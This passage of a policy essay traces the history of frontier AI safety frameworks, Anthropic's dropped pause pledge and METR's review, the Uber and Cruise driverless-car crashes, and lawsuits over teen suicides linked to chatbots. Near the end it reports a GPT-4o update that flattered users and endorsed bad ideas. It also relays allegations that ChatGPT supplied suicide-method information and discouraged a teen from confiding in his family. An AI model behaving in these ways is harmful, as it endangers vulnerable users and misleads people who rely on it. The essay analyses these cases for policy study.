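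Anthropic's founders also had a strategic motive. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practice pushes its competitors to match it. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was spreading fear to shape rules in its own favour. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged the company's leaders to be sincere. However, a company can sincerely believe in a rule that also benefits it.

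OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic credits its own policy with encouraging both. The order of events fits that claim, but governments were also pressing for such policies. Britain had asked the leading developers to set out their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Google DeepMind's framework appeared days before the next summit, in Seoul.

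Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that point.

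Twelve companies had published frameworks by the spring of 2025. Meta and xAI published theirs within days of the Paris summit, and xAI's was only a draft. This looks like the socialisation of late adopters that Finnemore and Sikkink describe. Still, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already adopted the norm, which would have achieved little without them.

### What the laws took over

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, tried to make the norm compulsory in 2024 with a bill called SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it covered the largest models even if no one used them for anything risky. He asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended an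 approach based mainly on disclosure. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that approach. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

| Text | What it requires | What fell away, or stays with the developer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Nothing. It would have required a safety plan before training, a way to shut the model down and yearly outside audits, and would have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | All of it |
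| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Signatories write a framework, go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable, usually bring in outside evaluators, and report serious incidents | Each signatory sets its own test of what is acceptable |
| SB 53, California (signed 2025, in force 2026) | Large developers publish a framework and follow it, report on each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers | The outside audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on unreasonably risky releases |
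| RAISE Act, New York (signed 2025, in force January 2027) | Much the same as SB 53, with 72 hours to report a safety incident | A ban on unreasonably risky releases, which the legislature had passed, and fines of up to $30 million, cut to $3 million |

The two American laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, legally require companies to write, publish and follow a framework, but let each company decide what its framework commits it to. Karnofsky's explanation is that policymakers, in his experience, cared enormously about whether a practice was feasible without slowing the industry, so they found it much easier to require what developers already did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company frameworks as a foundation for both laws and the EU's AI Act. The frameworks gave legislators something to copy, as their designers had hoped, but also limited what legislators required.

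The European code comes closest to binding the decision itself. Signing is voluntary, but the duties it covers come from the EU's AI Act, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach them. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that they do.

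Companies have also separated the document they advertise from the one the law can enforce. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how it meets the Californian and European requirements, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its main policy. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. In comments reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, says that Anthropic was the first company to separate the two and that its compliance document is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal use of models. If Calvin is right, a developer could abandon a promise in its main policy without breaching the document it wrote for the regulator. The first laws relied on companies' accounts of their own practices, but California returned to outside audits in 2026.

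### Anthropic drops the pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy contained the most demanding promise in any of these texts. If a model was about to reach the next capability level before the matching safeguards were ready, the company would pause development and deployment until they were. The October 2024 revision restated the commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

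From the start, ARC Evals had advised companies to allow themselves to continue development if competitors were pressing ahead dangerously and every other remedy had failed, provided they told their boards and governments plainly that their work was no longer safe. Anthropic's policy had similar language. Karnofsky admits that it was still easy to get the impression that the company had bound itself unconditionally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

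Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, split the old commitments into steps Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do and steps the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says of the industry-wide steps that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It now promises to delay a model only in two situations, both involving models able to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

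1. Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

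Neither covers the situation that most worried the policy's first readers, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and added in April that it might do so. If it justifies going ahead with a model largely by arguing that others are just as dangerous, the board and the Trust must both approve the risk report.

Anthropic gave several reasons. A careful company that stops alone lets the least careful ones set the pace and loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. When a model neared a threshold, the tests had been too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act. The US government had shifted its focus from safety rules to competitiveness. One company might also be unable to achieve the higher safeguards by itself. RAND, a research institute, had concluded that protecting model weights against the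 top-priority operations of the most capable states was "currently not possible".

Karnofsky also gave a reason that reflects less well on the old policy. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. Declaring that a model had crossed one would have forced a pause that could badly damage the company, with little visible benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls, but he is describing from experience the production pressure that Barkett and colleagues list as a cause of drift. His account suggests that a harsh penalty for crossing a threshold can bias the assessment of whether a model has crossed it.

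Critics raised several objections, and Karnofsky answered most of them himself. Some said that Anthropic, by abandoning the pledge first, was telling its competitors they could do the same. He replied that no frontier company was going to pause alone because of such a policy, and that a principled revision now would do less harm than a hurried one when the time came to pause. Others said Anthropic could have kept the pledge and openly invoked the exception when it had to. He thought the public would have paid little attention, since the evidence of danger would have been unclear, and that other companies would have learned that they could break such promises without consequences.

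A harder objection is that Anthropic had signed the Seoul commitments, which included a promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its threshold, with no exception for when rivals were careless. Calvin lists the abandoned pledge alongside the company's vast purchases of computing power and its use of Claude to speed up its own research. Amodei replied with examples of decisions that had put Anthropic at a disadvantage, such as aggressively filtering biology questions, supporting SB 53 and delaying Mythos. Those decisions are evidence about the company's character, but the pledge was meant to let outsiders rely less on judging that character.

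The record on the fourth question from the first section is therefore mixed. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 commitment at what it called reasonable cost. Keeping its pledge to pause would have been far more burdensome, and Anthropic withdrew the pledge before a pause was required.

### The frameworks in late 2026

The new policy was soon tested too, on its threshold for automated research. Anthropic reaches this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also reaches the threshold if AI capabilities improve at double the normal rate, plausibly in large part because of automation, and further acceleration is likely.

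"Double" here means two years' progress in one. Suppose that computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, multiplying effective scale by 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate would take an 81-fold gain in a single year, not an 18-fold one. Doubling the researchers' productivity might not be enough, because twice the input does not necessarily bring twice the progress.

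In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. It had given METR access to an unredacted version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, read METR's wider study of Anthropic and thought they had.

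On 9 November Anthropic wrote that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. The next day it stated in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. The filing, as quoted by Zinner, based this on what the company expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

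Karnofsky reads the old policy as requiring a pause or a slowdown if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed the corresponding line. The new policy requires Anthropic to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish its findings for outside review. Anthropic must delay only if one of the policy's two conditions about competitors holds, and it judges for itself whether either does.

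The episode is weak evidence for Karnofsky's prediction that a company would be more honest about risk once honesty no longer triggered a pause. It is weak because investors can sue over misleading statements in a share-sale filing, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic did later delay training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, but Amodei presented the delay as voluntary.

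OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, with two levels for each. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at "Critical" needs them during development too. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company had stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, although fear of machine-written propaganda was a main reason it withheld GPT-2. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation later that year.

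OpenAI had also included an exception for careless competitors ten months before Anthropic's change. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the adjustment does not raise the overall level of risk. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and while some of its training was paused, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* links the rewrite to the finding that Astra might be at the Critical level.

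### Developers outside the norm

People who argue that restraint is pointless if others show none are right that such developers exist. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, did not sign at Seoul. In December 2025 it released v3.2, a model it described as only slightly behind the best American ones. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the model's documentation. DeepSeek may have run tests and kept the results to itself, but outsiders had no way to know.

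The omission matters more for DeepSeek than it would for OpenAI because DeepSeek publishes its weights. Anyone who downloads them can remove the model's safeguards, and DeepSeek can't recall the copies. Transformer thought v3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but worried that a developer with no habit of testing would not notice when a later model was dangerous.

Some signatories have also been late to publish safety documentation. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model's safety documentation some weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July but did not publish a model card, the usual summary of tests, until August. Both companies had frameworks at the time, at least in draft. By Finnemore and Sikkink's reasoning, the criticism that followed is evidence that the norm existed. DeepSeek was also criticised for its omission, but it may not need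 its critics' approval.

### Rules their authors can rewrite

Before joining Anthropic, Karnofsky (2024) made the general case for adopting safety commitments even though nobody yet knew how to write them well. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, he points out that nuclear regulators can put numbers on a limited set of accidents and drug regulators can demand trials, whereas the AI systems that worry people most do not exist yet, and mature methods could take decades to develop. He proposes that companies treat safety policies like products, releasing a rough version early and improving it as they learn. He asks critics to worry less about a framework's lack of rigour than about how often the company revises it and whether the company resolves the open questions listed in it.

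Anthropic does well on the first of those measures, but the direction of its policy changes is less reassuring. It has published nine versions of the policy since 2023, five of them in 2026, with a public list of changes.

Some of Anthropic's revisions tightened its safety policy. In April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers, and in July Anthropic committed to disclosing every redaction. Other revisions loosened the policy. In 2024 the company doubled the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six, explaining that frequent testing had got in the way of better testing. On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. In July 2026 it specified that its research threshold would not count as crossed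 if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI.

Each change came with a plausible reason. Karnofsky says, for example, that security against sophisticated insiders was never realistic in the time available. Yet when a company narrows a requirement just before it applies, outsiders can't tell whether the company has learned something or is avoiding a burden. Companies have a reason to fix a poor product because it loses them customers. They have less reason to fix a safety policy that is too weak, because most of the harm falls on people who never agreed to it, but they quickly feel the burden of one that is too strict. Without outside pressure, revisions will therefore tend to weaken the rules, even if everyone at the company means well.

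Karnofsky's argument works better for safeguards than for limits. ASL-3 made many departments co-operate on blocking jailbreaks, and he believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same robustness without it. Non-binding targets can work this way too. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company aimed to find jailbreaks in its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all its paid outside testers combined, and declared the goal met in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic assessed the result itself, but the goal was specific enough for someone else to check. A promise to stop, however, is useful only if it constrains the company when it would rather continue, so a promise the company can withdraw at that moment does very little.

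The usual remedy is outside review. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries, and propose independent auditors with deep access to confidential information. They define four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. METR's work at Anthropic goes further than most, since METR saw extensive private data and published a conclusion that differed from the company's. But METR also disclosed, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that the material could help other developers go faster. The public therefore cannot check METR's conclusion, and METR has no power to make Anthropic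 act on it.

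## Driverless car crashes and the duty to report them

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Unlike the harms debated by GPT-2's critics and the writers of safety frameworks, which nobody had yet observed, this death involved a named product and was documented by recordings accurate to a tenth of a second. It also had an outside investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that establishes the causes of transport accidents but cannot make rules. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), took twenty months.

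### The crash in Tempe

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The software had been driving for about 19 minutes when it first detected Herzberg, about 350 feet ahead.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected her. The software classed her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
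| 5.2 | Lidar detected an unknown object, which the software assumed was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | It switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It classed her as a bicycle, at first stationary and then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | It classed her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classed her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, recognised an emergency and held back from braking |
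| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator turned the wheel |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Its sensors had tracked her throughout, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It therefore could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. Uber had also not programmed the software to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk, although its operators routinely encountered people doing so and trained for it.

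Uber's braking rules made things worse. The software treated a situation as an emergency if it called for braking harder than about three-quarters of the car's maximum on that road, or for an unusually abrupt change in braking. It then waited one second, without alerting the operator, in case the danger was a false alarm. After that, it would brake up to its limit if that could still prevent a collision. If not, it only sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even though hitting the pedestrian at a lower speed might have saved her life.

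Volvo had built the car with its own collision warning and automatic braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said that the two sets of radar could interfere and that the braking system had no mechanism for prioritising conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated twenty variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in seventeen and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and came from the manufacturer, but a British research centre, Thatcham Research, got broadly similar results on a test track with a dummy.

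The operator, who had completed the same route 73 times, was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but treated that failure as a typical result of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that rarely fails.

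In autumn 2017 Uber cut the crew in each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, even though its checks between April 2017 and February 2018 had caught eighteen people using their phones. It had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations was also its safety manager. The NTSB attributed these failings to an inadequate safety culture. It found that Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight also contributed to the crash.

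Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that Uber dropped the second person from its test cars because everything was going so well, and he attributed "complacency" to both the company and its operator. His account resembles the drift that Vaughan described at NASA.

### Eight years of recommendations

Some rules existed before the crash. California had required a permit to test automated vehicles since 2014. In December 2016 Uber put cars on San Francisco's streets without one, and the state revoked their registrations. The immediate effect was that Uber moved the cars to Arizona, which required no application and whose governor welcomed them. Seventeen days before Herzberg's death, the governor signed an executive order that asked for a written statement of compliance, but only from companies testing with nobody in the car, so it did not apply to Uber.

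In November 2019 the NTSB made six recommendations to four recipients and asked them to reply within 90 days. Two of its web pages, *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* and *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, record what happened to the recommendations.

| Recipient | What the NTSB asked for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | A complete safety management system | Uber changed its testing within nine months of the crash, then sold the unit. The NTSB closed the recommendation in April 2024 |
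| Arizona | Applications with a plan for managing risk, reviewed by experts before testing | The governor suspended Uber after eight days. The NTSB was still awaiting the state's response in April 2026 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle standards | Compulsory safety self-assessments, which the agency would evaluate | It declined in March 2020. The NTSB still rated the response unacceptable in April 2026 |
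| The association of state motor-vehicle administrators | A warning to other states, urging them to adopt similar requirements | The NTSB closed the recommendation in December 2020 |

Uber acted fastest. It stopped testing the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that sounded a chime when the driver looked away. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, after solving the radar problem by changing the frequency of its own radar units. Uber made these changes before the final report, but investigators had been telling it about the problems as they found them. Transport Topics quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, urging other developers to follow: "You do not have to have the crash first."

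Arizona punished Uber after the Tempe crash, but when the NTSB published its report, any other developer could still test in the state exactly as Uber had. Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, published guidance within four months of the crash, and state officials told investigators that the crash had significantly influenced it. Pennsylvania's permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state obtained one.

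NHTSA already invited developers to publish safety self-assessments, but by the time of the NTSB's report only sixteen had done so, while sixty-two held Californian permits. NHTSA (2020) defended its refusal with the usual argument for waiting, that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information and that a voluntary approach was the quickest route to transparency and safety. The NTSB conceded that standards for how well software perceives the road would be hard to write. But the check it was asking for was easier and did not require regulators to understand lidar. They would look at whether companies had sensible safeguards during testing, such as a way to tell if the operator was watching the road.

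Jennifer Homendy, an NTSB member who had spent fourteen years writing laws, objected to wording that only encouraged action. She said there was "a big difference" between "should" and "shall", according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*. The NTSB presented its findings to the Senate and attached its open recommendations to its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM*, a response to NHTSA's early ideas for a rule. NHTSA never made the self-assessment compulsory.

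### The Standing General Order

In June 2021, more than three years after Herzberg's death, NHTSA made crash reporting compulsory. Its Standing General Order applies to named companies, including carmakers, software developers and operators of driverless fleets. It covers automated driving systems, which are meant to do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed at the same time but need a driver's constant attention. NHTSA already had the legal power to demand such reports, so it did not need a new statute. It amended the order in August 2021, and again in 2023 and 2025.

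The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). It covers crashes in which the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash began. The company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if someone died or went to hospital, if any vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an airbag deployed. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle had to be towed away. Less serious crashes involving those systems go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or in some cases less, such as when no other vehicle was involved. A news story or a customer's complaint counts as learning of a crash, even if the company has not verified it. The penalty can reach $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

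NHTSA publishes the crash reports every month, including the company, the vehicle, the conditions and a description of what happened. Companies may ask it to withhold the description, the software version, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. An outsider would most need these three items to understand why a crash happened.

Earlier versions of the order gave companies a day to report the most serious crashes. The 2025 amendment extended the deadline to five days, added the $1,000 threshold and stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes when the only trigger was a tow-away. It also ended some paperwork, including monthly reports from companies with nothing to report. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* recalls speculation that the new administration would repeal the order altogether. NHTSA's chief counsel, quoted in FleetOwner's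 *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025), said the changes would let manufacturers "develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process". The order still covers serious crashes, and would cover both the one that killed Herzberg and the later Cruise crash.

The order would not have prevented Herzberg's death, because it required reports only after a crash. The NTSB had asked for scrutiny before a car goes on the road. A reporting rule was much easier to write, since NHTSA did not have to decide how safe a car should be. The agency can still use the reports to open defect investigations and force recalls.

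### Why the counts mislead

NHTSA's first release of the data, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes involving Level 2 systems over about ten months, and 273 of them involved Teslas. Headlines concentrated on Tesla, but many Teslas transmit crash data automatically, while some other manufacturers learn of a crash only if the owner tells them. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company may report more crashes simply because it has better data, and that the figures are not statistically representative.

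The NTSB investigated two fatal 2024 crashes involving Ford's Level 2 system, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, and found that Ford had no way to learn about reportable crashes. It concluded that the completeness of the Level 2 data "cannot be assured". In 2026 it recommended that NHTSA require new cars with such systems to notify the manufacturer of crashes automatically.

Companies also don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. A fleet with 100 crashes in 50 million miles has a lower crash rate than one with 10 crashes in a million miles, but looks far worse by number of crashes. The same crash can appear more than once if two companies hold different information about it. A fall in reports after June 2025 may partly reflect the new reporting thresholds.

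It is also hard to judge fault or future danger from crash counts. Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving its cars in self-driving mode in the eighteen months before the Tempe crash. In 33, another vehicle hit Uber's, usually from behind, and in two, a passer-by vandalised the car. Uber's cars struck something only twice, a bent bollard and a parked car. That record provided almost no evidence of whether the software could cope with a pedestrian in the road.

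### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

The hardest test of the reporting duty was a crash in San Francisco. In August 2023 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had won permission to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a woman crossing a street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began pulling over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries, and the human driver fled.

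Cruise met state and federal officials the next day and played a video of the crash, but did not tell them about the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it had seen footage only up to the first stop and learned of the rest from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had meant to show all of it, that a poor internet connection had probably interfered, and that nobody had then explained what the officials might have missed. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators more than a plan to deceive. But a poor connection could not explain why Cruise had also left the dragging out of its written report to NHTSA under the Standing General Order.

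The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and in November it recalled the software in 950 cars and its chief executive left. In 2024 Cruise settled with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, for $112,500, and NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. Also that year, in a deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, citing growing competition and the time and cost of expanding the business.

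All three penalties were for what Cruise told officials or failed to tell them, not for the injury. The reason for the permit suspension is less clear, because the DMV cited misrepresentation but also found the cars unsafe for public operation. Cruise might have lost the permit because its car dragged someone, even if it had been candid from the start. But the timing suggests that disclosure mattered a great deal, since the DMV let the cars keep running for three weeks and acted only after it had seen the full video.

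Disclosure is also easier to enforce than safety. Officials could establish that Cruise's report was false by comparing it with the video, but punishing the company for unsafe driving would have required a standard for how software should behave after a collision, and none existed. The fines came to about $2.1 million, which was trivial for a subsidiary of General Motors, so the DMV's power to take away the permit was the more serious threat. California had that power before the crash, and the federal reporting duty was already two years old, so officials could sanction Cruise without writing new rules after the crash.

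### The rules in late 2026

California still has the more demanding system. The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a person in the car, testing without one, and public deployment. A company also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. Companies must train their operators, test under controlled conditions first, and report collisions to the DMV within ten days. Applicants for driverless testing must also monitor their cars remotely.

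Under a California law that took effect in July 2026, police can issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and emergency officials can order fleets out of an area. Legislators passed the law in 2024, after driverless cars had repeatedly got in the way of San Francisco's firefighters.

Federal law requires much less. The NTSB noted in April 2026 that there were still no federal requirements for managing risk when companies test automated driving systems on public roads. Cars must meet the ordinary vehicle standards, and those without a steering wheel or other traditional controls usually need an exemption. NHTSA opened one of its exemption programmes to vehicles built in the United States as part of an effort to speed up development (Mayer Brown, 2025). The Standing General Order remains the main federal requirement specific to the technology. Mondaq's *NHTSA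 to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* reported in 2025 that the agency planned to make the order permanent. It gave the order's expiry date as April 2026, but the order's own text sets a term of three years from its reissue in April 2025. Congress could go further, but the options in the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) include keeping the status quo and reducing federal requirements.

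Recent incidents have so far led to recalls and recommendations more often than binding rules. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars drove past stopped school buses. The National Transportation Safety Board had recommended in 2020 that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration check how developers' safety plans dealt with school buses, and it rates the agency's response as unacceptable.

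### The value of an independent investigator

Without the NTSB's investigation, the Tempe crash could easily have been blamed solely on a driver watching television. She told investigators she had been using Uber's tablet, which was part of her job, but the tablet's data and her streaming records contradicted her. The NTSB also found that her inattention was only one of several failures. It traced the others to particular decisions that Uber could then reverse, such as discarding an object's history and removing the second operator.

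The NTSB also had no rules of its own to defend, so it could name Arizona's oversight as a contributing factor and call NHTSA's guidance inadequate. NHTSA was unlikely to do that in an inquiry into itself. NTSB reports do not assign legal blame, and courts cannot admit them as evidence in civil suits for damages, which gives companies a reason to cooperate. Uber supplied its crash data and reran the crash with newer software. The fullest public account of Cruise's conduct came from lawyers Cruise was paying, and it appeared only after the company had lost its permits.

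But the NTSB cannot compel anyone to act, so it depends on others. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. Only the operator was convicted, after pleading guilty to endangerment in 2023, although the NTSB had described her behaviour as showing a predictable human weakness. The NTSB's main remaining tool is its public list of unanswered recommendations. The list makes inaction visible and gives legislators a ready proposal for the next policy window, but Arizona and NHTSA had still not acted after more than six years.

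## Teenage suicides and rules for companion chatbots

No agency like the NTSB investigates deaths that may involve a chatbot. Most public information about the two best-known cases comes from lawsuits by the boys' parents, so the accounts below are allegations unless stated otherwise.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024. He had been using Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play fictional or celebrity characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google on 22 October. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide* (Miller and Lennett, 2024) summarises her claim that he had become dependent on the characters. The suit also alleged that the chatbots drew him into sexualised conversations, and that he had told one of them about his suicidal thoughts.

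Adam Raine, who was 16 and lived in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. According to the Raines' *Complaint* (2025), Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding in it by late autumn. The complaint alleges that the chatbot gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from turning to his family, and that OpenAI's systems tracked his decline but never intervened. His parents blame deliberate design choices, including a memory that stored personal details and a tendency to agree with whatever he said.

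OpenAI denies responsibility. In a filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" of the product. It also says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The Raines accept that ChatGPT sometimes mentioned crisis services, but say it then continued the conversation. Both accounts could be accurate, in which case the dispute is over whether a referral is enough.

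Neither death was widely known when it happened. Garcia sued almost eight months later, and the Raines sued after four and a half months. The lawsuits were the focusing events by Birkland's definition, because the public and policymakers learned of the deaths through them at the same time.

### An update withdrawn for flattery

On 25 April 2025, two weeks after Adam's death, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising terrible ideas and endorsing whatever they told it, a fault researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. This update cannot have affected Adam, but his parents' complaint alleges that earlier versions of GPT-4o were already sycophantic.

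OpenAI explained the failure in a post on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to reward agreement. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The model did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. A few expert testers said it felt slightly off but, like the engineers at Morton Thiokol, could not prove their concerns. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the model because the other results were good, a decision it later called wrong.

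OpenAI then said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even if the only evidence was testers' impressions, and it promised tests for sycophancy and an optional trial phase for users. In October it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for new models. No law required these changes, and OpenAI made the first of them before anyone had sued it over Adam's death.

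Reverting one update was easy because the previous version was ready to use, but retiring GPT-4o altogether was harder. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying customers within days because many were attached to it and protested. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* dates GPT-4o's removal from the consumer app to 13 February 2026, almost six months after the Raines sued.

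### How quickly the companies acted

Garcia and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025. The table shows the number of days from the lawsuit against each company, and from that hearing, to the company's main changes.

| Company and date | Change | Days after lawsuit | Days after hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, October 2024 | Pop-ups with a suicide helpline, and a notice after an hour's use | 0–1 | – |
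| Character.AI, 12 December 2024 | Announced a separate model for under-18s | 51 | – |
| Character.AI, 25 March 2025 | Weekly activity summaries for parents | 154 | – |
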